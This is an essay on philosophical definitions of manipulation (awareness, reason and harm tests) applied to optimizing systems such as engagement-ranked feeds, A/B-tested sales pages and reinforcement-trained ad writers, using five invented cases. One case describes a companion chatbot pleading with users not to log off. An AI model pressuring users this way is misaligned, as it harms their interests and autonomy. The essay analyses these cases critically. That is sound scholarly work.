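# Awareness-based and harm-based definitions of manipulation by optimizing systems

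## What manipulation means, and five cases to test definitions on

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel or choose that is neither open argument nor force. The word comes from the Latin for hand, and in its older sense a doctor manipulates a fracture and a worker manipulates heavy machinery. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first use of the psychological sense in English to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Few papers followed until the 2000s, when work on "nudging" citizens towards better choices revived interest in the subject. Worries about online services have since added to that interest.

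Much online influence comes from optimizing systems, or optimizers, which are programs that try outputs and keep those that raise a measured score, such as minutes watched or sales. Optimizers can shape feeds, sales pages and chatbots, and most people would call some of the results manipulative if a person had chosen them. Often nobody did, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. Three tests recur in attempts to define manipulation or decide which influences to ban. Under the awareness test, an influence is manipulative if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. Under the reason test, it is manipulative if it bypasses or misdirects the target's reasoning. Under the harm test, it is manipulative if it damages the target's interests.

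### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Philosophers usually begin by separating manipulation from its neighbours, and the borders turn out to be rough.

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets them weigh those reasons themselves. For example, a doctor might persuade a patient to take a drug by explaining why it is medically necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) compares this with a variant from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. In the variant, the doctor makes it clear that a refusal will upset him, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes the drug to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation. Other kinds of influence involve neither argument nor manipulation. *How philosophy might contribute to the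 practical ethics of online manipulation* (Barnhill, 2022) points out that someone who pays a babysitter a fair wage, or makes a friend laugh with a joke, influences another person without manipulating them.

Coercion works by threat or force. The amount of pressure cannot be what separates it from manipulation, although some writers describe manipulation as moderate pressure, stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion. Cohen gives a counterexample in which two strangers want your shoes. A gang member stops you in an alley and promises to beat you if you keep them. In the same alley, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. Many people would find the offer harder to refuse than the threat, yet we call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

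Deception gives someone a false belief. Cohen describes a man in a foul mood who knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by "No clue!" to get rid of him. Cohen considers this a lie without manipulation, because the liar takes no interest in how the passer-by thinks and has no plan for him. Manipulation can also happen without a lie. People let a stranger go ahead at the photocopier more often if the stranger gives a reason, and experiments found that "because I have to make some copies" works as well as saying one is in a rush. The statement about making copies is true but gives no reason to let the stranger go first. Other philosophers treat deception as a kind of manipulation, so it remains disputed whether the lie to the passer-by is manipulative.

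Nudging is the deliberate use of subtle, non-coercive influences to get people to make better choices. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level nudges customers towards it. People disagree about whether this is manipulative, and defenders of nudges often say that something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview. This reply depends on Jones doing it on purpose. A program that moves a product to eye level because sales rose when it was there falls somewhere between Jones and the ordinary jostling. The program has no plan for anyone, but the product is there because of the effect that placement had on sales.

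Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the person's circumstances. In his example, a man who has been refused admission to a psychiatric clinic climbs a water tower. The police who talk him down believe he is suicidal and bring him back to the clinic. He has manipulated the police psychologically, by changing what they believe, and the admitting officer situationally, because the officer knows about the scheme but still has little choice but to admit him. A website can manipulate shoppers psychologically with a false claim about stock, which changes what they believe, or situationally with a pre-ticked box, which changes what happens if they do nothing.

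### Two questions, and doubts about any definition

In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle divides the subject into two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. The answer to each question limits the plausible answers to the other. For example, if manipulation includes every influence other than persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then it is wrong to dress well for a date, which few people will accept.

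Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. Most would let an interrogator play on a bomber's feelings if that were the only way to find a hidden bomb. One way to allow for such cases is to say that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. Another is to say that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which lapses entirely in some settings, such as sport, where players feint. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it smooths over awkwardness between people. Besides harm, the leading explanations of why manipulation is wrong, when it is, are that it undermines a person's autonomy and that it treats a person as a device to operate.

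There is a practical reason to keep the two questions apart. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) take up Allen Wood's argument that "it can be manipulative" sounds like an informative answer when someone asks what is wrong with social media. If "manipulative" meant "wrongful", the answer would amount to little more than saying that social media is wrong because it is wrong.

Some philosophers doubt that the identification question has a tidy answer. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is combinatorially vague. The word is associated with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but none of them is necessary or sufficient by itself. Cohen's 2025 book similarly treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies to an influence more or less strongly depending on how closely it resembles the clearest examples, with no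 sharp boundary. Noggle still defends a single definition, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The debate continues, and Michigan Publishing's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists new papers by both Cohen and Noggle.

Barnhill thinks that consensus on a definition is unlikely and that practical ethics can manage without it. When people call an online influence manipulative, she would ask which feature provoked the charge (is it covert? does it contain falsehoods? does it play on a weakness?) and then whether that feature is objectionable in that setting. Her example is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which contacted persuadable voters about the particular issues they cared about most. If every message was true, then on one account this was not psychological manipulation, because it worked through the voter's understanding. On another account, the answer depends on whether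 thinking about two or three of a candidate's policies is thinking enough. Anything the label would settle, we would have to settle anyway in asking whether this kind of targeting is objectionable in a campaign. She argues that a strict definition can also do damage by leaving out cases. If manipulation must be hidden, an advertisement that openly stokes racial fear would not be examined as manipulation.

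Cardiff University's blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) makes the opposite complaint. It argues that a long list of warning signs is hard to turn into design rules or regulation, because a measure that addresses one item, such as more transparency, may interfere with another, such as preventing harm. It is also unclear why influences with nothing in common should all meet with the same disapproval or the same ban. This is a fair point about optimizers in particular, because anyone who trains or regulates one needs a rule that can be applied to a very large number of outputs. But the rule only has to identify a detectable feature worth preventing, which is close to what Barnhill recommends. It does not have to define manipulation. The awareness, reason and harm tests can therefore be compared as tools even if Ackerman and Cohen are right about the word "manipulation".

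### How an optimizer selects its outputs

The basic procedure is short.

1. People or software produce several variants of something: a headline, a page layout, a reply.
2. The system shows different variants to different users.
3. It records a score for each variant, such as clicks or purchases.
4. It keeps the variant with the best score, and often starts again from there.

When users are randomly split between two variants, this is an A/B test, a standard tool of web design. The Cardiff University post draws on the designer Harry Brignull's account of fully automated versions, in which the software also puts the winning variant on the site. A designer who only wanted a good page can end up publishing one full of dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

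Newer optimizers train a model to write the variants. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that Meta built for advertisers. The advertiser types in some ad text, a language model suggests alternatives, and the advertiser picks which to run. To train the model, the team collected past ads that differed only in their wording and marked the wording with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the preferred one. From these pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that gives a higher score to text of the kind that won. The language model then wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring text more likely. In simplified form, the quantity that training pushed up was:

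score = reward − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of its starting version, length is the length of the ad, and α and β set the size of the two penalties.

The team tested the resulting model, AdLlama, on 34,849 US advertisers over ten weeks in early 2024. Advertisers who had it got click-through rates 6.7 percent higher than those who had a model trained only to imitate selected ads. Nothing in the study suggests that the extra clicks came from manipulative wording, and they may have come from clearer ads. But a click from someone the ad alarmed raises the score as much as a click from someone who found what they needed. Even for the advertiser, clicks are only a proxy for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues note are the real goal but too rare to give a steady signal.

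AdLlama's training score counts clicks on ads. A conversion optimizer is scored on how many people take a wanted step, such as buying or subscribing. An engagement optimizer is scored on use of the service itself, measured by clicks, time spent and return visits. The social network X released the code of its main feed on 20 January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the feed ranks posts by predicted engagement. X's documentation describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. They include the probability that a user will stop scrolling at a post and the time the user will spend viewing it, according to the Substack newsletter codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. An earlier release, from when the company was still Twitter, appeared to leave out predictions of whether a user would pause. The Knight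 First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* approved of this omission on the ground that such signals amplify posts people cannot help staring at.

X's list also includes the probability that a user will block an author, report a post or click "Not interested". These predictions are the closest the system comes to recording what users would rather not see, and they help only with posts that annoy someone enough to act. Otherwise, nothing in the loop represents why the user clicked or stayed, or whether the user was better off afterwards. A designer can add such a measure, but the basic procedure doesn't need one.

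### Five invented cases

The following cases are invented, and the outcomes are stipulated so that each criterion has something definite to work on.

1. A feed's software registers that one user lingers on posts about illness late at night. Viewing time counts towards the score, so the feed fills with such posts at that hour. The user has no idea why they keep coming, and grows anxious and short of sleep.

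2. A subscription service leaves the choice of its sales page to automated testing. Out of every 100,000 visitors to a plain page, 3,000 subscribe, and 300 of those later regret it. A second page has a countdown to the end of an offer that does not really end. It gains 4,200 subscribers, of whom 1,470 regret it. The software keeps the second page.

3. An exercise app starts new users on three sessions a week, a default that won in testing because people who had it exercised more. Users do not notice the default. Later they are glad of it.

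4. A companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, pleads with users not to log off. There is no disguise. Users can see what the plea is for, and many stay up talking for longer than they wanted to.

5. An app reminds a user to renew a prescription, and the message states its purpose, which is to keep the user from running out of tablets.

| | Harmful | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
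| Hidden | 1. Night-time illness posts; 2. False countdown | 3. Unnoticed exercise default |
| Open | 4. Chatbot's plea | 5. Reminder with a stated purpose |

The awareness test and the harm test give the same verdicts on cases 1, 2 and 5, so the choice between them depends on the exercise default and the chatbot. The reason test has no axis in the table because its verdict depends on how each influence acts on the user's thinking. Case 5 is included to identify criteria that are too broad, since any criterion that classified this reminder as manipulation would also classify many ordinary, helpful messages that way.

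Case 2 has numbers because the same page affects people differently. The countdown raises subscriptions by 40 percent, adding 1,200, and multiplies regrets almost by five, adding 1,170. Subscribers without regrets increase only from 2,700 to 2,730, but the software counts only total subscriptions. The case belongs in the hidden row, even though the timer is in plain view, because visitors cannot see that the deadline is false or that they are being shown this page because it sold more subscriptions than the honest one.

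## Influence the target is unaware of

People may see a countdown without noticing how it affects them, so the awareness test needs to specify what makes an influence hidden. In an influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as influencing their decision-making "intentionally and covertly", "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The vulnerabilities may be biases that most people share, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see, or may be personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

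*Online Manipulation*, a longer law-review article by the same three authors from the same year, ranks these parts. Only hiddenness is strictly necessary. A hidden influence works by exploiting a vulnerability, and close targeting makes it more effective and more worrying. In their view, someone must also intend the influence to stay hidden, because people expect natural and accidental causes to affect them unnoticed but do not expect other people to meddle with their decisions. The awareness test omits this condition so that it can apply to software that has no intentions.

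The idea that targets of manipulation are unaware of the influence is older than the online services it now describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an early version to the political theorist Alan Ware, who wrote in 1981 that the target of manipulation does not know, or does not understand, how someone else is affecting his choices. In 2005 Alan Strudler described manipulation more narrowly, as changing a person's behaviour by a process that succeeds only because the person does not know about it. In current work on AI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines manipulation partly by what the target is aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing the tactics of language models, describes manipulation more cautiously, as often covert.

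### From hidden influence to lost autonomy

Susser and colleagues' argument for the definition runs roughly as follows.

1. People can usually tell when someone is persuading or coercing them.
2. A person who can see an influence can weigh it, resist it or allow for it. A person who cannot see it can do none of these things.
3. Manipulation steers a decision without offering reasons to weigh, as persuasion does, and without removing the acceptable alternatives, as coercion does.
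4. Only a hidden influence can steer a decision in this way, so manipulation is hidden influence.
5. Autonomous people act for ends and reasons that they recognize and accept as their own. Manipulation gets in the way of this, and so it wrongs them.

In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late. She can offer overtime pay, threaten people's jobs, or argue that shoppers stay out later in summer. In each case the staff know what she is doing and decide for themselves, even if the threat leaves them only one acceptable choice.

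Persuasion is harder to recognize in another of their examples. You love martinis, worry about your weight and plan an evening of drinking. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues say that your friends manipulated you because they hid their plan. But the articles gave you a reason you already cared about, and if the articles are accurate, this looks like persuasion with a hidden plan. Susser and colleagues accept that a manipulated person can still decide rationally, because their definition depends on awareness. The same reasoning would apply to a feed that learned to show accurate articles about alcohol to people who drink, but many people would hesitate to call that manipulation.

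### Influence in plain sight

Critics have concentrated on the claim that people can weigh any influence they can see. Michael Klenk's 2021 reply to the definition, *(Online) Manipulation*, collects several counterexamples. In one from Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, though she may know exactly what he is doing. In another, from Moti Gorin, an office worker openly drinks in front of a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, so that she will relapse and lose a promotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the examples of a teenager who nags for a new phone and friends who press someone to smoke. Most people would call all of these manipulative, though none is hidden.

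Susser and colleagues suspect that in many cases where the target is aware of the tactic, the manipulator tried to hide it and failed. In the other cases, they argue, either the target could not resist, which makes the influence coercion, or she could have resisted but did not, which means that bad reasons persuaded her.

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that open influence need not be coercion when it works. If it had to be, a spouse who gave in to open seduction could plead coercion as an excuse for adultery. Pharmaceutical companies often choose attractive sales representatives, and doctors know why. Cohen infers from the companies' continued spending that this works anyway, but no one thinks the representatives coerce the doctors. Openness also normally leaves the target with more control, so if an open appeal to guilt were coercive,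 a concealed one would be even more so, and little would be left to call manipulation.

The suggestion that bad reasons moved the target fits some cases poorly. Cohen describes a daughter whose mother complains about a trivial decision and brings up how hard it was to raise her. The daughter sees through the complaint, knows the matter is none of her mother's business, and does not accept the complaint as a reason, but it still sways her.

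Klenk's online examples have the same form. Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's software favours posts that stir up strong feelings, yet she still comes away from the site more resentful of the left. Both cases are invented, so they are evidence only of how we use the word "manipulation". But there is other evidence that knowledge gives limited protection. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know about AI are just as likely to be deceived as anyone else.

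Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices it in time. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would manipulate an inattentive buyer but not an alert one, although he does the same thing to both. Klenk thinks this puts responsibility in the wrong place, because it suggests that victims ought to have paid attention and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

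Susser and colleagues can meet part of this objection. They compare manipulating to deceiving, which, unlike lying, requires an actual effect on someone's mind. Because such effects are hard to establish, they prefer to judge "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This notion is more useful for judging an optimizer. A few visitors may notice that the countdown never really ends, but the page still works on everyone else, and a regulator can judge it without finding out who noticed.

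Klenk grants that the hidden-influence definition has the advantage of separating manipulation cleanly from coercion. His own account allows the two to overlap. On that account, a manipulator does not care whether the influence reveals reasons to the target.

### Unawareness without manipulation

Klenk notes that a nurse does not manipulate an anaesthetized patient during an operation, although the patient is unaware of what the nurse does and could not easily become aware of it. Unawareness therefore cannot be sufficient for manipulation. The full definition excludes the nurse, who hides nothing and exploits no weakness in the patient's decision-making. The awareness test has no condition on intention, so it needs some other limit. Restricting it to influence on decisions would exclude the nurse but not a search engine that puts the most relevant pages first, because the ranking changes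 what users read and few of them could easily find out how it works.

Strudler's condition, that the influence works only because the person is unaware of it, does better here. A relevant ranking would help just as much if users understood it, whereas the countdown would lose much of its force if visitors knew that the offer did not end. The exercise default might well survive disclosure too, since users are glad of it. But the condition also excludes any influence strong enough to work on people who know about it. If the user in the night-time case learned that lingering on a post brings more posts like it, the posts might still hold his attention, and the feed would then not count as manipulative.

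Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, deny that manipulation always undermines people's autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations have shaped their choices and prompts them to reconsider. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses the change. She meets the usual philosophical conditions for autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her because it influences her life so strongly.

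Someone who accepts the hidden-influence definition can deny that the app manipulated Cordula, since it hid nothing from her. Klenk and Hancock's more general point is harder to avoid. We can ask how a person came to endorse her reasons, and then how she came to accept the grounds for that endorsement, and manipulation could have entered at any stage. If every such influence destroyed autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous. They conclude that a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. For the exercise default, that evidence could come from asking users, once they know about it, whether they regard three sessions a week as their own choice.

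### Hiding only the intention

Some philosophers link manipulation to hiding the intention behind an influence rather than the influence itself. You may notice that a salesman is flattering you and still be wrong about what he wants. Radim Bělohrad holds that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Gregory Whitfield requires that the manipulator's methods obscure her intentions and make them deniable. Both accounts fit Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning his ruin.

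Definitions that require influence to be hidden or deniable do not fit the case of a teenager who nags a parent for a phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants, and it is hard to see why the nagging should work only if the teenager could deny wanting it. Bělohrad responds that although a target may see through a manipulator, the manipulator could not be fully explicit about what she is doing. Cohen's counterexample is open-label placebos. Doctors tell patients that the pills are placebos, and growing evidence indicates that the pills still help. Cohen counts this as manipulation that works even when it is fully explained.

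Optimizers raise a different difficulty, because there may be no relevant intention to hide. Cohen describes a company that makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm, and buyers then assume the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. An automated test could select blue without anyone at the company having a view about colours. The company's general aim of selling more pills is not hidden. If choosing blue is manipulative only because the company conceals its intention, then the automated choice is not manipulative, even though it affects buyers in the same way.

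### What has to be hidden

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the originators of nudging, agrees that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks hiddenness is too hard to specify to serve as a definition. For example, it is unclear whether a government that requires graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work.

People may be unaware that an optimizer is choosing what they see, or unaware of its method, its goal or the personal data it used. What people are unaware of differs across the five invented cases. We assume that the feed's user knows that software picks the posts, that the chatbot makes the same plea to everyone, and that people can guess a system's goal if they know roughly what it is for.

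| | That a system is choosing | Its method | Its goal | Personal data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Night-time illness posts | Known | Hidden | Known | Hidden |
| 2. False countdown | Hidden | Hidden | Known | None |
| 3. Unnoticed exercise default | Hidden | Hidden | Known | None |
| 4. Chatbot's plea | Known | Known | Known | None |
| 5. Reminder with a stated purpose | Known | Known | Known | Known |

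If influence counts as hidden only when people do not know that a system is choosing what they see, the night-time posts are not manipulative. The user knows that his feed is personalized, even though he does not know why a post about a rare illness has appeared at one in the morning. Knowing about the personalization may do little to protect him. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarize, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 percent detected the bias in the suggestions.

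Anyone can guess that a feed exists to hold attention and a sales page to sell. If the only test were whether the target knows the goal, none of the five cases would be manipulative, not even the false countdown. This is another problem for the view that manipulators need to hide only their intentions.

Only the night-time posts involve hidden use of personal data. Such use is also prominent in a real case that Susser and colleagues discuss. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Susser and colleagues consider aiming advertisements at teenagers in such moments manipulative beyond any doubt, because few of them would know why they were seeing that advertisement just then. Facebook denied using the information for this purpose. A criterion based only on personal data would miss the countdown, however,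 because the countdown treats all visitors alike.

If influence is hidden when the target does not know the method, the hidden cases are the illness posts, the countdown and the exercise default, the same ones that seemed hidden at first. But a method can be described in any amount of detail. Suppose the prescription app tried twenty wordings of its reminder and kept the one that the most people acted on. Users do not know this, so even the reminder's method is partly hidden.

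On the approach suggested by Susser and colleagues' reply to Sunstein, a method of influence is hidden when people's ordinary assumptions about it are wrong. People get by on rough but reliable assumptions about why things are as they are. A smoker who sees a graphic warning assumes that health officials want to put people off smoking, and can understand the warning without knowing any psychology. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. Users of the prescription app correctly assume that the reminder is there to help them renew, whereas visitors to the sales page wrongly assume that the offer ends when the countdown does. The feed's user may assume that the posts reflect what he likes, when they reflect what he finds hard to stop looking at.

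The same approach helps to explain why Susser and colleagues judge two of Uber's practices differently. Uber showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. Susser and colleagues call this clearly manipulative because the maps misled drivers about where the work was. They are less sure about Uber's practice of lining up the next ride before the current one ends, which drivers can see happening.

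The exercise default is harder to classify because users who never notice it make no assumptions about it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues define a covert influence as one that people are unaware of and could not easily discover, so the default might not qualify if the app's settings display it. Their law-review article instead joins two similar conditions with "or", so unawareness is enough. Susser and colleagues call a comparable nudge, healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, plausibly manipulative, and add that its benefits might justify it.

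### Whether disclosure can itself manipulate

In *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), Wang argues that publishing a method can also be a means of manipulation, even though it seems the obvious remedy when the trouble is that the method is hidden. Wang's example is the FICO algorithm, which more than 90 percent of US lenders use to judge creditworthiness. Information about the data behind a FICO score is public. Borrowers learn that paying bills on time counts in their favour, come to regard the scoring rules as natural and scientific, and stop asking whether the rules are arbitrary or unfair. Lenders profit from the borrowers' good behaviour.

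Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, accepts Wang's conclusion that disclosing an algorithm can be manipulative, but rejects the argument for it. Wang takes from Susser and colleagues the idea that manipulation exploits vulnerabilities, but leaves out their requirement that it be hidden. Klenk doubts that a tendency to follow norms is a vulnerability, since sociability would then be one too. It is also unclear whether disclosure makes borrowers worse off. If the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone explained it, and there is no evidence that borrowers would have rejected it if it had been kept secret. For Klenk, disclosure is manipulative when a firm chooses its form for some purpose other than revealing reasons to users. For example, explaining an algorithm in a video would be manipulative if the firm chose a video to make itself look good, but not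 if it chose one because people learn well from videos.

The awareness test can give different results for FICO depending on what borrowers must be aware of, because they may know how the scoring works without knowing whose interests it serves. Wang gives a simpler example in a 2023 reply to Ulrik Franke, who had questioned how much people need to worry about manipulation by transparency. Companies can publish explanations of their algorithms to reassure the public and avoid stricter regulation. Readers may learn something true about the algorithm and still misunderstand why the company published the explanation.

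Companies can also disclose their methods to regulators without telling users. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) calls this "audit transparency" and describes it as access to a system's design, training data and outcomes. An auditor could establish that the countdown is false without any visitor finding out. The page would still be manipulative under the awareness test until the company changed it, but the company would have a reason to change it.

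Full and truthful disclosure of how an algorithm works can leave users worse off. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, model a platform that sells two products and earns more from one of them. Its algorithm chooses which product a shopper sees first and can base that choice on which one suits the shopper better. When shoppers do not understand the algorithm, the platform earns the most by showing the more profitable product first. When they do understand it, they can infer something about which product suits them from the order, and the platform can design the algorithm with that in mind. Transparency helps shoppers if the resulting algorithm discourages them from searching further, and harms some or all of them if it encourages more searching. In the harmful case, the platform can persuade shoppers in this new way only because they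 know how the algorithm works.

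## Bypassing or misdirecting reason

Guilt trips and nagging are difficult for the awareness test because the target usually notices them. The reason test depends on how an influence affects the target's thinking, and philosophers have defined bypassing or misdirecting reason in at least four ways. On the strictest definition, manipulation produces behaviour without any deliberation. A much looser one includes every influence that works by something other than reasons. Two kinds of account fall between these. On trickery accounts, manipulation gives people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. On reason-tracking accounts, it makes them respond less well to the reasons they have.

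### Influence that skips deliberation

The usual example of strict bypass is subliminal advertising. If an unnoticed message could make people drink Coke, it would change their behaviour without giving them anything to think about, and most people would call it manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, but says that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well such methods work. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence that engages motives people do not know they have, though he does not claim that all manipulation is like this.

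Ordinary manipulation rarely bypasses reason. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, and someone who falls for an exaggerated claim has weighed it. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle notes that even this does not count as conditioning if Skinner simply came to believe that his lecture was more interesting from there.

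Of the five invented cases, the exercise default comes closest to strict bypass, because users who never notice it do not deliberate about the number of sessions. A visitor who sees the countdown on the sales page, however, may reason carefully from the false deadline. A rule against strict bypass would therefore be more likely to prohibit the exercise default than the countdown.

### Any influence other than reasons

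Joseph Raz wrote in 1988 that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One way to develop this idea is to define manipulation as bringing something other than reasons into the target's deliberation. On this definition, manipulation is the opposite of rational persuasion and includes guilt trips and nagging.

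Many innocent influences also bypass or misdirect reason. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet may put a smoker off smoking without telling him anything new. Someone who dresses up for an interview hopes to make a good impression, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is normally like. Asking someone to imagine being the victim of an unkind act may appeal more to feeling than to fact. One could reply that a fitting emotion is a response to reasons, so a smoker's fear of cancer is rational. But then we need to know which appeals to emotion are fitting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

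Noggle concludes that no technique is manipulative in itself. A psychologist can use conditioning as therapy, to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient believes she has reason to do. A vivid description of starving children can lead someone to give their suffering the weight it deserves. Other people can use the same techniques to brainwash someone or play on their emotions. If Noggle is right, any list of manipulative techniques will contain some that have innocent uses, and this applies to the lists used to test language models.

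Sunstein's 2016 definition is more moderate. It defines manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for rational thought. Because of the word "sufficiently", pictures on cigarette packets need not count as manipulation, but the word is hard to apply. People need to reflect more on a mortgage than on a chocolate bar, and the definition does not specify how much is enough for either. Christiano (2021), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, objects that people often reason badly without realizing it and sometimes persuade others with the same bad reasoning. The listener's reason has not been sufficiently engaged, but Christiano does not think a sincere speaker has manipulated anyone.

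Sunstein more recently wrote, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), that manipulation "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This deals better with the sincere speaker, who need not be disrespectful. But a program that keeps whichever page sells the most has no attitude towards its visitors. To apply the wording to an optimizer, we would have to take "respect" to describe what its outputs do, and then we would again have to decide how much reflection is enough.

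### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In his 1996 paper, Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow a person's beliefs about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Noggle defines acting manipulatively as trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

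This explains how people can manipulate each other with the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious because her employer is considering lay-offs. She and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds her about her job to bully her into agreeing to visit his. Her job may well be at risk, but that has nothing to do with whose family they should visit. The night-time illness posts can work similarly. Each may be accurate, yet a long run of them can make illness seem a much more pressing danger to the user than it is.

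Claudia Mills gives a narrower account, in which a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. Noggle replies that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. For example, a man may sulk until his friend agrees to his choice of restaurant, even though it is her turn to choose. He may tell her nothing she did not know, but he wants her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should.

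Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators can also succeed when the target's mind works as it should. He imagines a politician who does not care about the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although the voters were right to accept the arguments. The example is more convincing as a criticism of the politician than as an account of the voters' reasoning. If an optimizer settled on sound arguments because they brought in the most subscribers, we could not object to the arguments under the reason test.

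### Pressure and weakness of will

Pressure is a harder problem for trickery accounts. Klenk describes a terrible cook named Mark who tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. If Mark means it, Carola's belief is true and her alarm is reasonable, but his threat still looks like manipulation.

Some philosophers respond by defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when manipulators aim it at a weakness they believe will make the target unable to resist. The two-part definition covers more cases, but it does not explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

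Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* proposes that trickery and pressure both involve a mistake. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, which means against her own judgement about what is best. For example, a mother who has decided that her son should not have a phone might buy him one because she cannot stand the nagging. She believes nothing false, but by her own standards she has made a mistake. Noggle develops this "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book, in which trickery induces a faulty state of mind and manipulative pressure induces a weak-willed choice. Michael Cholbi's work suggests one way this could happen: resisting temptation may wear people down until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

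Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. The mother might sensibly decide that peace in the house is worth the price of a phone. In another of Klenk's examples, Taylor hates drinking but joins in at a fraternity house because he needs the cheap room. If he needs it badly enough, drinking with the others may be his best option, and then he has made no mistake. Noggle's account would then imply that nobody manipulated him, but Klenk regards peer pressure of this kind as a standard case of manipulation.

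### Responding worse to reasons

Reason-tracking accounts describe the damage in more general terms. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. This would exclude a graphic warning that makes a smoker take a real danger seriously. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. On Massimo Renzo's account, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Their targets may then fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

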